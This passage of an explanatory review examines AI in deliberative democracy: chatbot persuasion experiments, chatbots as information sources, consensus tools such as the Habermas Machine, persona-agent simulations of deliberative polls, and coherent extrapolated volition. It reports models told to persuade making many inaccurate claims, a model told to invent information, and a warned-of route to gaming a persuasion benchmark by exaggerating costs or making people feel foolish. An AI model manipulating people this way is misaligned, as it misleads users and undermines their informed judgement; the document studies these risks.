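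Hewitt and colleagues found no overall difference between the six models in their effects on opinion, but this is limited evidence that the effects are similar, because only about 43 people discussed each topic with each model. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between two models on a proposal has a margin of error of about 0.6 points, which is close to the size of many shifts in deliberative polls.

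Hewitt and colleagues also warn against training models to score well on their benchmark. Democrats in Dallas turned against baby bonds apparently because of the cost, but a developer could train a model to produce the same fall in support by exaggerating that cost or making supporters feel foolish. Either method would score well, because the benchmark measures only how far opinions moved. A model could also score worse for giving people better information than the polls did. They therefore recommend investigating large differences from the poll results one at a time, especially where a difference would benefit the company that made the model.

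### Chatbots as sources of information

Hewitt and colleagues did not test participants' knowledge, so their study cannot show whether people learn anything from chatbots. In their main experiment, Luettgau and colleagues asked 1,147 people in Britain how far they agreed with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19. Participants then researched two of the four subjects, some with a chatbot and some with a search engine, and rated the statements again.

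Doing research made people more inclined to believe the true statements and less inclined to believe the false ones. The gains were almost the same with chatbots and search engines, though chatbot users took about 18 minutes instead of 20. In a second experiment, with 1,711 people, those who used a model told to be persuasive ended up no worse informed than those who used an ordinary one. Taylor and Richey found similar results in the United States in *AI chatbots and political learning*. They gave people questions about crime rates and vaccine safety, and ChatGPT users learned more than people without internet access and about as much as Google users.

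Researching a subject also made people in Britain agree more with progressive views on it and less with conservative ones, to the same extent whether they used a chatbot or a search engine. So the shift did not depend on anything specific to chatbots. It might have come from the facts themselves or from a political lean that websites share with the models trained on them. Adding a search-engine group to the DeliberationBench experiment would help show whether conversation matters. If reading alone produced the same association with the polls, the conversation would have added little.

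### Persuasion with many claims

A chatbot told to persuade uses information differently. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 people in Britain talk to one of 19 models, which argued for an assigned position on one of 707 issues. The researchers gave the models various strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to the listener's moral values. Telling a model to provide facts and evidence worked best. It moved opinion by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as it could. Tailoring the arguments to the listener added less than one point.

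The most persuasive models and strategies also tended to be less accurate. Across conversations, 81% of the claims that Hackenburg and colleagues checked were more accurate than not. When told to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, but only 62% of them were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods would produce about 22 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate.

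Inaccurate claims do not seem to have made these conversations more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to invent information, it made more inaccurate claims but changed opinions no more than before. The inaccuracy seems more likely to be a by-product of making so many claims.

Later experiments compared how well AI and people persuade. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), the people included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved it by 4.6 points more. The systems wrote replies about five times as long and sent them almost instantly. When the researchers limited the systems to human length and speed, their checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation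 to 12, and the systems were no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against AI.

Hackenburg and colleagues also found that people could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people thought their partner had lied or made things up. The feeling of having learned a lot was associated as strongly with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. DeliberationBench participants' ratings of how accurate their chatbot seemed are therefore a poor measure of whether it had informed them.

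Most of the effect had faded when the researchers contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. AI's average effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. The policy shifts in Dallas had mostly faded too, so fading doesn't distinguish persuasion from deliberation.

### Why more facts can leave someone less well informed

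A selection of true facts can mislead someone, so checking every claim would not solve the problem. Suppose ten true facts bear on the rent subsidy. Each of the five in its favour raises a resident's support by two points on a 100-point scale, and each of the five against it lowers her support by two points. If she starts at 50 and learns all ten, she stays at 50. A chatbot that argues for the subsidy and gives her only the five favourable facts moves her to 60, and one that argues against it and gives her only the other five moves her to 40. In both cases she can answer five more quiz questions correctly, but she is ten points further from the opinion she would hold if she knew all ten facts.

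The experiments in Britain show that this is a practical concern. Hackenburg and colleagues chose both left-leaning and right-leaning positions, and the models used the same methods to persuade people whichever position they were assigned. If a model can persuade one person to support a policy and a similar person to oppose it, at most one of them has moved towards informed opinion.

This result may differ from that of Luettgau and colleagues, who found that a persuasive chatbot did no harm to knowledge, partly because of whether the user or the model led the conversation. Luettgau's participants were trying to find things out and could ask about whatever they wanted to check. Hackenburg and colleagues measured agreement with the position the model was defending, which a one-sided case could readily increase.

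A chatbot could present both sides, as a deliberative poll does. To test whether this worked, researchers could have each participant talk to one model arguing for a policy and another arguing against it, in random order. If people who heard the case for the policy last ended up more favourable than people who heard it first, their opinions would still depend on which side they had heard last, and Railton's condition that the order of learning makes no difference would not be met.

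Chatbots can also ask questions instead of making claims. The Stanford Daily's *HAI’s Digital Economy Lab launches deliberation platform in DC* (2025) describes a platform that leads users through a Socratic dialogue and that Washington, D.C. used in city proceedings in July 2025. Questions may help people work out what follows from their own values, but they can't correct a mistake about the budget that nobody in the conversation has noticed.

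### Helping people find common ground

Some systems use AI to help people deliberate with one another. The best known is the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, which Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and their colleagues presented in 2024. It helps groups of up to five people agree on a statement about a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

Each member first writes a short paragraph giving an opinion and the reasons for it. One language model uses these paragraphs to draft possible group statements, for example 32. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the program combines the predicted rankings as in a ranked-choice election. The members then rank the leading drafts themselves and write criticisms of the winner. The models use the criticisms to produce a revised set, and the group chooses again. The process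 takes about 15 minutes per question.

Tessler and his colleagues found that participants endorsed these statements more than those written by human mediators, and that groups were less divided afterwards. When they repeated the study with a representative British sample, different groups moved in the same direction on some questions. They also checked whether the system ignored minorities, and found that after the criticisms it gave minority opinions more weight than was proportional to their numbers.

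The Habermas Machine reduced disagreement, which the DeliberationBench chatbots did not do. One possible explanation is that members of a Habermas Machine group read a statement that takes their opponents' opinions into account, which a person alone with a chatbot might never see. Conformity is another, since they also learn from the statement roughly what the rest of the group thinks, although participants hardly ever reported feeling pressure to adopt a view. Friendly conversation can't be the reason, because group members never talk to each other directly.

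Even if conformity played no part, less disagreement would not mean that people were better informed. The designers left out briefing materials and experts to test how well the system combined opinions. If all five members of a group overestimate the cost of foreign aid, the models can write a statement that represents their views fairly but repeats the mistake. The system could include a thousand people by dividing them into a hundred groups of ten and combining the groups' statements ten at a time, but the statement that so many people could most easily accept may have little content.

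A group may also need to hear opinions that none of its members hold. *Consensus or Diversity?* compares two AI assistants in Dutch discussions of divisive climate policies. One summarises the conversation and looks for common ground. The other uses opinion surveys to find perspectives missing from the group and presents evidence-based arguments for them, which is closer to what a moderator does in a deliberative poll.

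A better conversation doesn't necessarily change what people think about policy. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) gave one person in each pair arguing about politics online an AI assistant that suggested improvements to that person's messages. The other person rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let opponents express their views, but their positions on policy stayed the same. The assistant did not brief anyone on the issue, so this result fits the idea that opinions in deliberative polls change because of what people hear and not just because the discussion is civil.

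### Replacing the moderator

Stanford's automated moderator has a more limited job, since it doesn't argue or write statements. Stanford HAI reports that James Fishkin's team developed it with computer scientists because training thousands of human moderators would be too hard. Participants meet by video and queue to speak. In the events that *Beyond Polarization* (2026) analyses, each speaker has up to 45 seconds per turn. Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong explain in *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (2026) that the software also encourages quiet members to speak and keeps the group to its agenda, so that participants can run the discussion themselves.

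The software can't persuade anyone with a stream of doubtful claims, but it might fail in other ways. Its queue gives everyone a chance to speak, but it can't raise an objection the group has overlooked, as a human moderator could.

The developers compared a Japanese deliberative poll on the platform with an earlier one held in person with human moderators. Participants in the automated discussions were about as likely to say that taking part was valuable and that their group had considered opposing arguments. The two polls covered very similar topics, but with different participants and at different times. High ratings also don't guarantee the same changes of opinion, as the improved conversations in Argyle and colleagues' experiment show.

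Researchers in Finland designed a stronger test. They recruited 671 people from a random sample of the population and randomly assigned them to meet in person with a human moderator, online with a human moderator, or online with the automated one. Comparing the two online groups isolates the effect of the moderator, and comparing the two human-moderated groups isolates the effect of meeting in person. The researchers set out to compare how opinions formed and how much people learned. The automated moderator would be a good substitute only if both were much the same in the two online groups.

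## Can language models predict what an informed public would think?

A more radical proposal than automating the moderator is to replace the participants as well. Researchers tell a language model to answer as, for example, a 62-year-old shopkeeper from Busan who supports no party, and repeat this with several hundred other profiles. These persona agents answer a survey, read the briefing materials, exchange arguments and answer the survey again. Wali and Tayyab imagine a government agency that tries out a new tax policy on 10,000 of them instead of paying for citizen panels. If this worked, researchers could estimate informed opinion on questions that no survey has covered, and rerun the same event with different briefing materials.

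*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) sets two requirements for such a simulation. The agents' starting opinions should vary by age, region and so on as they do in the real population. The agents should also respond to one another, so that the discussion shapes what they conclude. To predict informed opinion, they also have to change their opinions for the reasons that people do.

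A simulation can produce the correct final figure without meeting these requirements. Suppose deliberation raises real support for a policy from 40% to 55%. A simulation that starts at 70% and falls to 55% gets the result right only because its errors in the starting level and the change cancel out, which may not happen on the next issue.

### Do the agents start where people start?

Jang and colleagues gave 640 Korean personas eight policy questions from two national surveys, four on the environment and four on the country's low birth rate. Each question offered two positions, such as stronger penalties for environmental harm or voluntary efforts by citizens and firms. With GPT-6-sol, the study's main model, the share of personas who chose the first position differed from the share of real respondents who did by an average of 31 percentage points. With the other five models, the average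 gap was between 23 and 31 points.

The personas' answers were also far too uniform. All of them preferred flexible working for parents to higher parental-leave pay, compared with 61% of real respondents. Only 11% of the personas preferred tax breaks for families to cash payments, compared with 56% of real respondents. Real opinion was fairly evenly divided on most questions, so guessing 50% every time would have missed by only about nine points.

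The gap was about as large when Jang and colleagues gave the GPT-6-sol personas the original questionnaire, with the longer lists of options that the real respondents had chosen from, so the difference in format doesn't seem to explain it. American personas did no better, missing US survey results by 33 points on average.

The first requirement also concerns differences between groups, which the personas failed to reproduce. The surveys allowed 110 comparisons, such as whether women supported a position more than men did. GPT-6-sol's personas got the direction right in 49 comparisons and wrong in 51, and the rest were ties. Personas within the same group also differed from each other much less than real people did. On questions that asked for a first and second choice, two real people of the same sex, education, age group and region gave the same pair of answers 4% to 8% of the time, compared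 with 46% to 47% for two matching personas.

A statistical simulation can at least predict that a group would split, such as 70 to 30, whereas persona agents tend to put nearly everyone on one side.

Without a persona, GPT-6-sol's answers differed from the survey results by 41 points. Giving it a person's age, sex, education and region reduced the gap to 30 points, but adding a written life story did not reduce it further, leaving a gap of 31 points.

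### Do the agents persuade one another?

For the second requirement, Jang and colleagues put the agents in groups of six, with three on each side. Each agent spoke once in each of three rounds, after reading everything said so far. The agents also answered a private survey before the debate and after each round. The transcripts look like good deliberation. GPT-6-sol's agents gave an average of 2.3 distinct reasons in their first turn and 4.1 by the end, and in the last round nearly every turn responded to a specific earlier point. Between 35% and 50% of the agents changed sides.

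The researchers then repeated the exercise with each agent able to see only its own earlier statements. Across the six models, 39% to 44% of agents changed sides, compared with 41% to 50% in the debates. In five of the models, the average final split differed between the two conditions by less than half an agent out of six. Other agents did somewhat influence individual groups, mostly on the one question that had divided GPT-6-sol's personas fairly evenly.

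People also change their minds without discussion, as the EuroPolis participants did before they arrived. But those participants had weeks to learn more, whereas the isolated agents received no new information. The agents' opinions shifted because of something already in the model or because they repeatedly wrote out an opinion.

The public's starting opinions hardly mattered either. On six of the seven questions that allowed the test, GPT-6-sol's groups ended in roughly the same place whether all six agents had started on one side, all six on the other, or three on each. These debates had no briefing materials, so the result can't be defended as good information leading very different publics to the same conclusion.

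A single line in the instructions could also prevent most of the changes of side. When Jang and colleagues reminded GPT-6-sol's agents at the start which side they supported, the share who changed sides fell from about half to 1% or less. In the other models, it fell to between 1% and 27%. A researcher could therefore make deliberation look powerful or useless by choosing whether to include that line. Readers of the transcripts probably wouldn't notice, because debates in which nobody changed sides scored at least as well for respect, justification and responding to others.

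### The Shin-Kori reactors

The most direct test used a real deliberative poll. In 2017 a panel of 471 South Koreans considered whether to resume or halt construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. The organising committee later published individual records from the first survey, without names. Jang and colleagues built 498 agents from these records, giving each a real respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party. The agents answered the survey, read a short summary of each side's case, answered again and then debated in groups of six.

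The summaries contained specific facts. The case for resuming mentioned that 1.6 trillion won had already gone into the project, and the case for halting that 3.8 million people lived within 30 kilometres of the site. The table shows the percentage in favour of resuming construction, among those who chose a side:

| | First survey | After information | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 |
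| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 |

The agents' initial support for resuming construction ranged from 29% to 89%. Reading the summaries reduced support in five of the six models, although support had risen slightly among the real participants. By the end, all six models had a majority for halting construction, while the real panel had a clear majority for resuming it. The closest simulation missed the real panel's final figure by ten points. Assuming no change from the first survey would have missed it by about two.

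The real panel changed more than shown by these percentages, which exclude undecided people. Undecided people made up 35.8% of the panel at first and only 3.3% by the end. As a share of the whole panel, support for resuming therefore rose from about 37% to 57%, and support for halting rose from about 28% to 39%. Much of the event's effect was to help undecided people make up their minds. When the agents could reserve judgment, between 11% and 67% of them did so in the first survey, depending on the model.

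Telling the agents their respondents' real first answers brought the simulated results closer to the real final result, and five of the six models then ended with a majority for resuming. This was mostly because agents took whichever side the researchers gave them. Where the real answer conflicted with what the agent had said after reading the summaries, 88% to 100% of agents ended on the side of the real answer. The agents were in effect copying the first survey, which was already closer to the final result than any of the simulations.

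Jang and colleagues also tested whether an argument's stated source affects how agents respond to it. They showed each agent an argument against its position and varied only the source label. With no source given, 75% of GPT-6-sol's agents switched sides. The share was 34% when the argument was labeled as an expert's, 18% when it was labeled as another participant's, and 93% when it was labeled as the agent's own previous statement. Real participants may also trust a stranger less than an expert, but a simulation in which agents discount each other's arguments this heavily is a poor model of discussion among citizens.

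All six models correctly stated the real panel's recommendation when asked directly. Prior exposure to the outcome doesn't explain their errors, though, because replacing the plant's name with an invented one brought none of them more than two points closer to the real result. Such exposure could still explain an accurate prediction in another study. A convincing test would therefore need a poll held after the model's training ended, with the prediction published beforehand.

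These simulations were much simpler than the event they imitated. Jang and colleagues switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning and used a larger model, Claude Opus 5.5, only to judge debate quality. Each agent's profile contained five facts, and each debate lasted three short turns. The real participants had three days with moderators, presentations and a chance to question experts. A fuller simulation with stronger models might do better, so the results are stronger evidence against current simulations than against simulating deliberation in general.

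### Reading a briefing in place of a weekend

Wali and Tayyab ran a similar test with America in One Room, the 2019 poll in Dallas. They gave language models profiles of the real participants, each listing 13 characteristics, and had the models answer the poll's questions as those participants before and after reading balanced briefing materials. They focused particularly on the five questions about the opposing party, where the real participants had become 0.21 points less hostile on a ten-point scale.

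Hostility rose by 0.50 points among GPT-5.1's personas and stayed almost the same among DeepSeek V3's. It fell by 1.04 points with Claude Sonnet 4.5, 1.36 with Gemini 2.0 Flash and 1.42 with Llama 3.3 70B, five to seven times the human change. An agency that relied on GPT-5.1 might conclude that deliberation increases hostility, while one that relied on Llama would greatly overestimate how much deliberation reduces it.

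The comparison somewhat disadvantages the models, because the real participants spent a weekend together and most of the personas only read. Meeting people from the other party could easily reduce hostility more than reading a document does. When Wali and Tayyab added simulated peers, the rise in hostility with GPT-5.1 shrank from 0.50 to 0.17, and the number of questions on which it moved in the wrong direction fell from four to one. The lack of peers may therefore explain part of GPT-5.1's error. Gemini's error grew from 6.5 times the human change to 18 times when peers were added, so the lack of peers can't explain it.

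Even the changes in the right direction are hard to trust. In another experiment, Wali and Tayyab replaced the briefing with encyclopedia articles on subjects such as gardening, chess and the history of pasta, and hostility fell by 0.75 points with both GPT-5.1 and Gemini. If we treat that as the effect of reading anything, the political content raised hostility by 1.25 points with GPT-5.1 and reduced it by 0.61 with Gemini. Studies of simulated deliberation therefore need a control group for the same reason that real deliberative polls do.

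Wali and Tayyab think the personas were following the model's stereotype of a party supporter rather than reasoning from the briefing. In a version that named the parties, GPT-5.1's personas agreed less with the same criticisms when they were about their own party than when they were about the other party. Gemini's personas did the opposite. This fits the stereotype explanation, but Wali and Tayyab acknowledge that it is impossible to tell from the answers alone what happens inside the model.

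The results were better on policy. GPT-5.1's answers moved in the opposite direction to people's on 12 of 47 policy questions, compared with four of the five questions about the other party. Three of the models answered only 20 questions with 100 personas each. All five developers have since released newer models, so the exact figures may already be out of date, but newer models need to pass the same test before anyone relies on them.

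Wali and Tayyab suggest running a small real poll first and using it to correct the simulation. If a model moves six points for every point people move, researchers could divide its shifts by six. This would work only if the ratio were stable across issues, and a model that exaggerates change on taxes may underestimate it on immigration. The real poll would also have to cover the kinds of question on which the model moves in the opposite direction from people, since dividing by six wouldn't correct the direction.

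### Asking a model what is good for people

A model could also skip the simulated weekend and judge directly what would serve someone's interests. Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, compared two ways for a model to vote on a person's behalf. As a delegate, it predicts how the person would vote. As a trustee, it scores how good a yes vote and a no vote would be for that person in the short and the long term. In one version, it combines the two scores for each vote like this:

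total = α × short-term score + (1 − α) × long-term score

It then votes for the option with the higher total. Suppose that, for a tenant, a rent subsidy scores 60 in the short term and 40 in the long term, while no subsidy scores 50 and 55. If α is 0.8, the subsidy wins 56 to 51. If α is 0.2, it loses 44 to 54. The scores are the same in both cases, so the outcome depends on the weight someone chose to give the future.

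Fulay and colleagues tried this with four models and 100 fictional American voters. On five subjects where experts largely agree, including vaccines and carbon emissions, giving more weight to the long term generally moved votes towards the expert view. Average support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%. But on contested subjects, it moved votes towards the answer the model gave when it wasn't representing anyone. With GPT-4o, agreement with that answer rose from 63% to 83%. Average support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%.

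These may be the same effect. On the subjects where experts agreed, every model's own position matched theirs, so a model that moved towards its own opinions would also have moved towards the experts'. A better test would include subjects on which the model's position and the expert consensus differ.

The models' votes on behalf of Republicans changed most between the two roles. On contested subjects, these votes matched the models' own positions 19% of the time when the models acted as delegates and 62% when they acted as trustees. For Democrats, the figures were 92% and 86%. The study can't show whether some Republicans would change their minds in this way if they knew more. GPT-4o invented the voters, so, as Fulay and colleagues acknowledge, there was nobody to ask whether either kind of vote represented them well.

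*Utility Engineering* (2025) describes a simulated citizens' assembly meant to give an AI system new preferences. The procedure bases simulated citizens on profiles from US census data, has each one choose between two outcomes, and trains a model to match the resulting percentages. It is closer to an ordinary poll than to a citizens' assembly, because the simulated citizens receive no briefing and don't discuss the choices.

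The profiles are realistic in some ways, but the procedure assigns each citizen to the Democrats or the Republicans at random. Nobody is an independent, and a rancher in Wyoming is as likely to be a Democrat as a teacher in Boston is. The paper includes checks that a model's preferences stay much the same when the language or wording of the questions changes. This consistency is useful for training, but the preferences could be consistent and still be ones that no real assembly would share.

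### Where predictions have worked better

Language models have had more success at predicting what people already think, especially when the models have plenty of information about those people. *Large Language Models in Politics and Democracy* (2024) surveys early work, including ElectionSim, which combined census figures with social media data and predicted American voting well. It also describes models trained on people's political preferences that could predict both individual and collective opinion.

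The agents in the Shin-Kori study usually identified which of two groups was more favourable to resuming construction. In 21 comparisons, two groups of real respondents, such as supporters of different parties, differed by more than five points in the first survey. Each model correctly identified the more favourable group in at least 17 of these comparisons, and two models got all 21 right. But the agents missed the groups' actual levels of support by 10 to 32 points on average. The models were also much worse at identifying the more favourable group in the general surveys, perhaps because those personas had no party affiliation.

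In another project, *Generative Social Choice*, researchers asked people for their views on abortion policy and had GPT-4 use the answers to write statements meant to represent the whole group. *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (Lazar and Manuali, 2024) reports that 84% of participants said their assigned statement captured their view excellently or exceptionally well. GPT-4 could work from people's own words, and those people could check the result. Neither is possible when a model predicts what someone would think after learning more.

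### Uses that need less accuracy

Simulated debates may still help people plan real ones. Jang and colleagues suggest using them to find arguments. People writing a briefing document could run many debates on the rent subsidy and look for objections they had missed. An expert can remove any false arguments, and the writers are no worse off if the agents miss some. But nobody can tell from a transcript whether 55% is the right level of support.

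*Too Open for Opinion?* (2025) likewise describes simulated debates as a cheap way to explore arguments before involving real participants. None of these studies tested how well simulated debates do this. Jang and colleagues had survey data on people's opinions but no record of their arguments to compare with the agents'. Transcripts of real deliberative polls would allow that comparison. Which arguments the agents missed would matter as well as how many, because agents that erase differences within groups may leave out the unusual experiences that people bring to a real discussion.

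Other planning tasks don't require agents to think like people. Alssadi, Alawaji and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Alternative-Based Information Systems for Deliberative Polling using an Agentic Simulator*, simulate voters on a platform that recommends a few arguments to each of them before they vote. They measure coverage, the share of all the reasons given so far that appear in the recommended arguments. If voters have raised ten reasons against a proposal and the recommended arguments contain six of them, coverage is 60%.

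The simulated voters' opinions never change, so the study can't predict the effect of deliberation, but it can expose weaknesses in the platform before a real vote. Coordinated voters could manipulate the rankings so that others saw far fewer of the reasons. Giving more weight to links between arguments that many people had made reduced the damage.

### What would be lost even if the predictions were accurate

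Lazar and Manuali argue that language models should not be used in formal democratic decisions, even if the models make no mistakes. They ask what reason the losing side would have to accept the result. After a majority vote, anyone can see how the votes produced the outcome, but when a model predicts what people want, the losers can't inspect the process or rule out bias or tampering.

Lazar and Manuali also value what taking part in politics does for people. Someone who delegates politics to an AI agent gets no practice as a citizen, and doesn't change her mind through meeting people she disagrees with. They think such meetings are valuable in themselves and also lead to better-considered opinions. They doubt that "ersatz deliberation" among AI agents would even produce good decisions, because real politics brings out knowledge scattered among many people and lets some of them propose something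 new. The lack of variety among Jang and colleagues' personas supports that doubt.

The first part of the objection applies especially strongly to persona agents. The statistical simulation in Ahlstrom-Vij's modelled democracy at least starts from the public's own survey answers. A persona simulation can produce a result without surveying anyone, so a citizen who objected to it could not point to any stage where her opinion counted.

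The objection is weaker against using simulations as forecasts, since a forecast doesn't take a decision away from anyone. A government might use one to decide which issues most need a real deliberative poll, but it might then treat the forecast as a substitute and never hold the poll. Lazar and Manuali do accept a role for language models in the wider public debate, where they could help people find, translate or simplify information. They also think models could eventually summarise responses to public consultations, if researchers first develop better ways to check that the summaries don't leave out minority concerns.

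## How close do these measures come to full-information preferences and extrapolated volition?

Some AI researchers have hoped to predict far more than the result of a deliberative poll. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) asked what a machine far more intelligent than people should do with its power. He thought that programmers who gave it a fixed list of moral rules would impose their own mistakes on everyone who came after them. He proposed that the machine instead work out what humanity would want under better conditions and act on that.

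In Yudkowsky's simplest example, a man named Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is for box A but his volition is for box B. Fred is much like the woman who misjudged the foreign aid budget, because a single fact would correct either person's mistake.

Yudkowsky then supposes that Fred comes from a remote island where nobody has heard of AI, and asks what Fred would want the machine's program to look like. Fred would need years of education to answer, and his answer might depend on how those years went. Yudkowsky calls this unpredictability "spread" and contradictions among a person's wishes "muddle." "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the conclusion to Fred as he is now. At a short distance, Fred would readily agree once he heard the explanation. At a medium distance, he would agree only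 after long education and argument, and at a long distance, he would find the conclusion incomprehensible.

### From Fred to humanity

The machine would have to model people as changed in several ways before their wishes could guide it. They would know more, as when Fred learns where the diamond is. They would also think faster, which for Yudkowsky includes thinking better. For example, someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might see a much simpler way after another week's thought.

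They would also be more like the people they wished they were. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is protecting others. His real motive is hatred, but he believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Yudkowsky would leave the killing out of Fred's volition, because the man Fred hopes to become would be horrified by it.

Finally, people would have "grown up farther together", so the machine has to predict how they would influence one another, rather than what each would become alone. It should then act only where their wishes converge. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, suggests that nearly everyone might agree that they don't want a machine to turn them into paperclips, so the machine should prevent that. But people might never agree on pizza toppings, so it should not intervene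 there.

The four ways of estimating informed opinion meet these conditions very unevenly:

| Condition | Statistical simulation | Fact experiment | Deliberative poll | Language-model simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knew more | Weakly: a top score on a general quiz | Weakly, but with the clearest evidence: one or a few facts | Moderately: many facts about one issue | Weakly: agents read a briefing, but often move the wrong way |
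| Thought faster | Only as far as high scorers have thought more | No | Weakly: a few days of reading and argument | In appearance only: agents give more reasons as they go on |
| Were more the people we wished we were | No | No | Not deliberately | No |
| Had grown up farther together | No | No | Weakly: a weekend with strangers | Hardly: agents have little influence on one another |
| Act only where wishes converge | Predicts how many would agree | Measures how many agree | Measures whether agreement grows | Predicts agreement, but the personas are far too alike |

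Deliberative polls come closest, but they cover only short distances, meaning changes of mind that people could easily explain to their earlier selves. A Republican who learned in Dallas that undocumented immigrants pay taxes, for example, could easily explain why he had changed his mind. Yudkowsky thinks people should stop at about this distance when helping a friend, because they predict each other badly and are too keen to interfere for someone's own good, but he would let a machine go further. Deliberative polls can't show whether anything could reliably predict people's wishes at a medium distance.

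These measures also fall well short of a full-information preference, which requires every relevant fact, though only for one person at a time. Full-information preferences and extrapolated volition differ on what should count as an improvement. Richard Brandt wanted to keep other people's prestige out of a person's reasoning, so by his standard a participant who comes to favor a policy because she admires its defender has made a mistake. Yudkowsky wants the machine to predict how people influence one another, although he would let it leave out influences that people don't value. Even if researchers knew exactly why participants changed their minds, the same change could count as an improvement under one theory but not the other.

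None of the four methods asks people what sort of person they want to be. *A Roadmap for End-to-End Robust Alignment* (Hoang, 2020) gives the example of someone who prefers cat videos but wishes they preferred videos about mathematics. Researchers could raise or lower authoritarianism in a statistical model just as they raise knowledge, but they would be choosing the ideal for the voters. A questionnaire could easily ask people about their own ideals. If the participants in Dallas had said beforehand that they wished they disliked their opponents less, their warmer feelings afterwards would be a small step towards becoming the people they wanted to be.

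Hoang describes learning someone's volition as mostly a problem of predicting what a better version of that person would prefer. Forecasters improve by comparing their predictions with outcomes, but nobody can observe this better version. Deliberative polls supply some outcomes, at least for people who have become slightly better informed, and a language model could learn from them.

### Leike's proposal

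Leike (2023), in *A proposal for importing society's values*, suggests doing roughly this. Jan Leike, who worked at OpenAI at the time, started from a practical problem. Chatbots constantly face questions about values, such as what to say to someone who asks about abortion, and companies mostly settle these questions by themselves. A reasonably representative panel of citizens costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, so real panels can't judge millions of replies. Leike would have people deliberate about some of the questions and train a language model to imitate them on the rest:

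1. Collect questions on which reasonable people with the same information would still disagree.
2. Hire people from varied backgrounds to deliberate about the questions, with AI assistants to find and explain the facts, and record what they say and decide. Each participant also writes a page or two about the experiences and convictions behind their views.
3. Train a language model to reproduce each participant's part in the discussion, given what that participant wrote.
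4. For a new question, have copies of the model with different backgrounds deliberate, and combine their conclusions into an answer.

Leike imagines that users could object to any ChatGPT reply by pressing a button beside it. This would start a simulated panel, whose discussion the user could read or join. If the panel disagreed with the reply, the case could go to a human reviewer. Leike would leave important decisions to real people.

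How the conclusions are combined in the last step matters a great deal, as Leike acknowledges. One option is quadratic voting, in which someone who casts *n* votes on a question spends *n*² credits from a fixed budget. Yudkowsky wanted a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity to be able to counter a weak, muddled one held by 60%, and quadratic voting is one way to allow that. If 60 people each spend one credit on a single vote and ten people each spend 49 credits on seven votes, the minority wins by 70 votes to 60. Real voters might sell their votes, but the designers of a simulation can rule that out.

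The third step needs evidence that a model can learn how people change their minds as well as what they say. Leike lists three checks. Researchers could measure how well the model predicts the transcripts, but this mostly rewards guessing people's exact words. They could ask participants how well it represents them. Or they could compare its decisions with those of a real panel, which he considers the most relevant check and the most expensive. The other two can't replace it, because participants can recognise their present opinions but don't know what they would conclude about a question they have never studied.

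The fourth step needs evidence that the model works on new questions, and there may be less training data for this than the number of participants suggests. If 500 people attend the same event, they all read the same briefing materials and hear the same experts, so the event is closer to one example than to 500 of how a different briefing would change opinion. A fair test would leave whole events out of the training data and have the model predict their results. The predictions would also have to be more accurate than assuming that nobody changes their mind, which did better than every simulation of the Shin-Kori panel.

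The attempts described so far have skipped much of this procedure. Leike cites *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) as a first step, because the researchers trained a model on the preferences of a varied group of people and tried several rules for combining them. But that is different from training a model on records of people learning and changing their minds. The forum post *democratic ai constitution round robin debate and synthesis* describes an experiment in which language models played groups such as liberals and environmentalists and debated a constitution for AI. The instructions specified what each group believes, so the debate could reveal little about what real liberals would conclude.

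Jang and colleagues, like Wali and Tayyab, also gave their persona agents instructions rather than training them on recorded deliberation. The agents' failures are evidence that instructions aren't enough, but a trained model might do better. Adding a life story did not make GPT-6-sol's personas more accurate, which is discouraging for Leike's proposal. But Leike's participants would write about themselves, which may be more informative.

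Leike presents the proposal as a concrete but intentionally limited step towards coherent extrapolated volition. The model would represent people's present values. If those values changed, researchers would have to record new deliberations, so the model could make moral progress no faster than people do. That is a drawback, but it means researchers could keep checking the model against people. Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023) stay even closer to actual people in *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*. They want institutions such as governments and firms, as well as AI systems, to use deliberative technology to find out what humanity wants.

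### Would the informed person still be the same person?

Leike worries about how to make simulated people wiser without changing their values, since education tends to change real people's values. Philosophers raised a similar objection to full-information theories in the 1990s.

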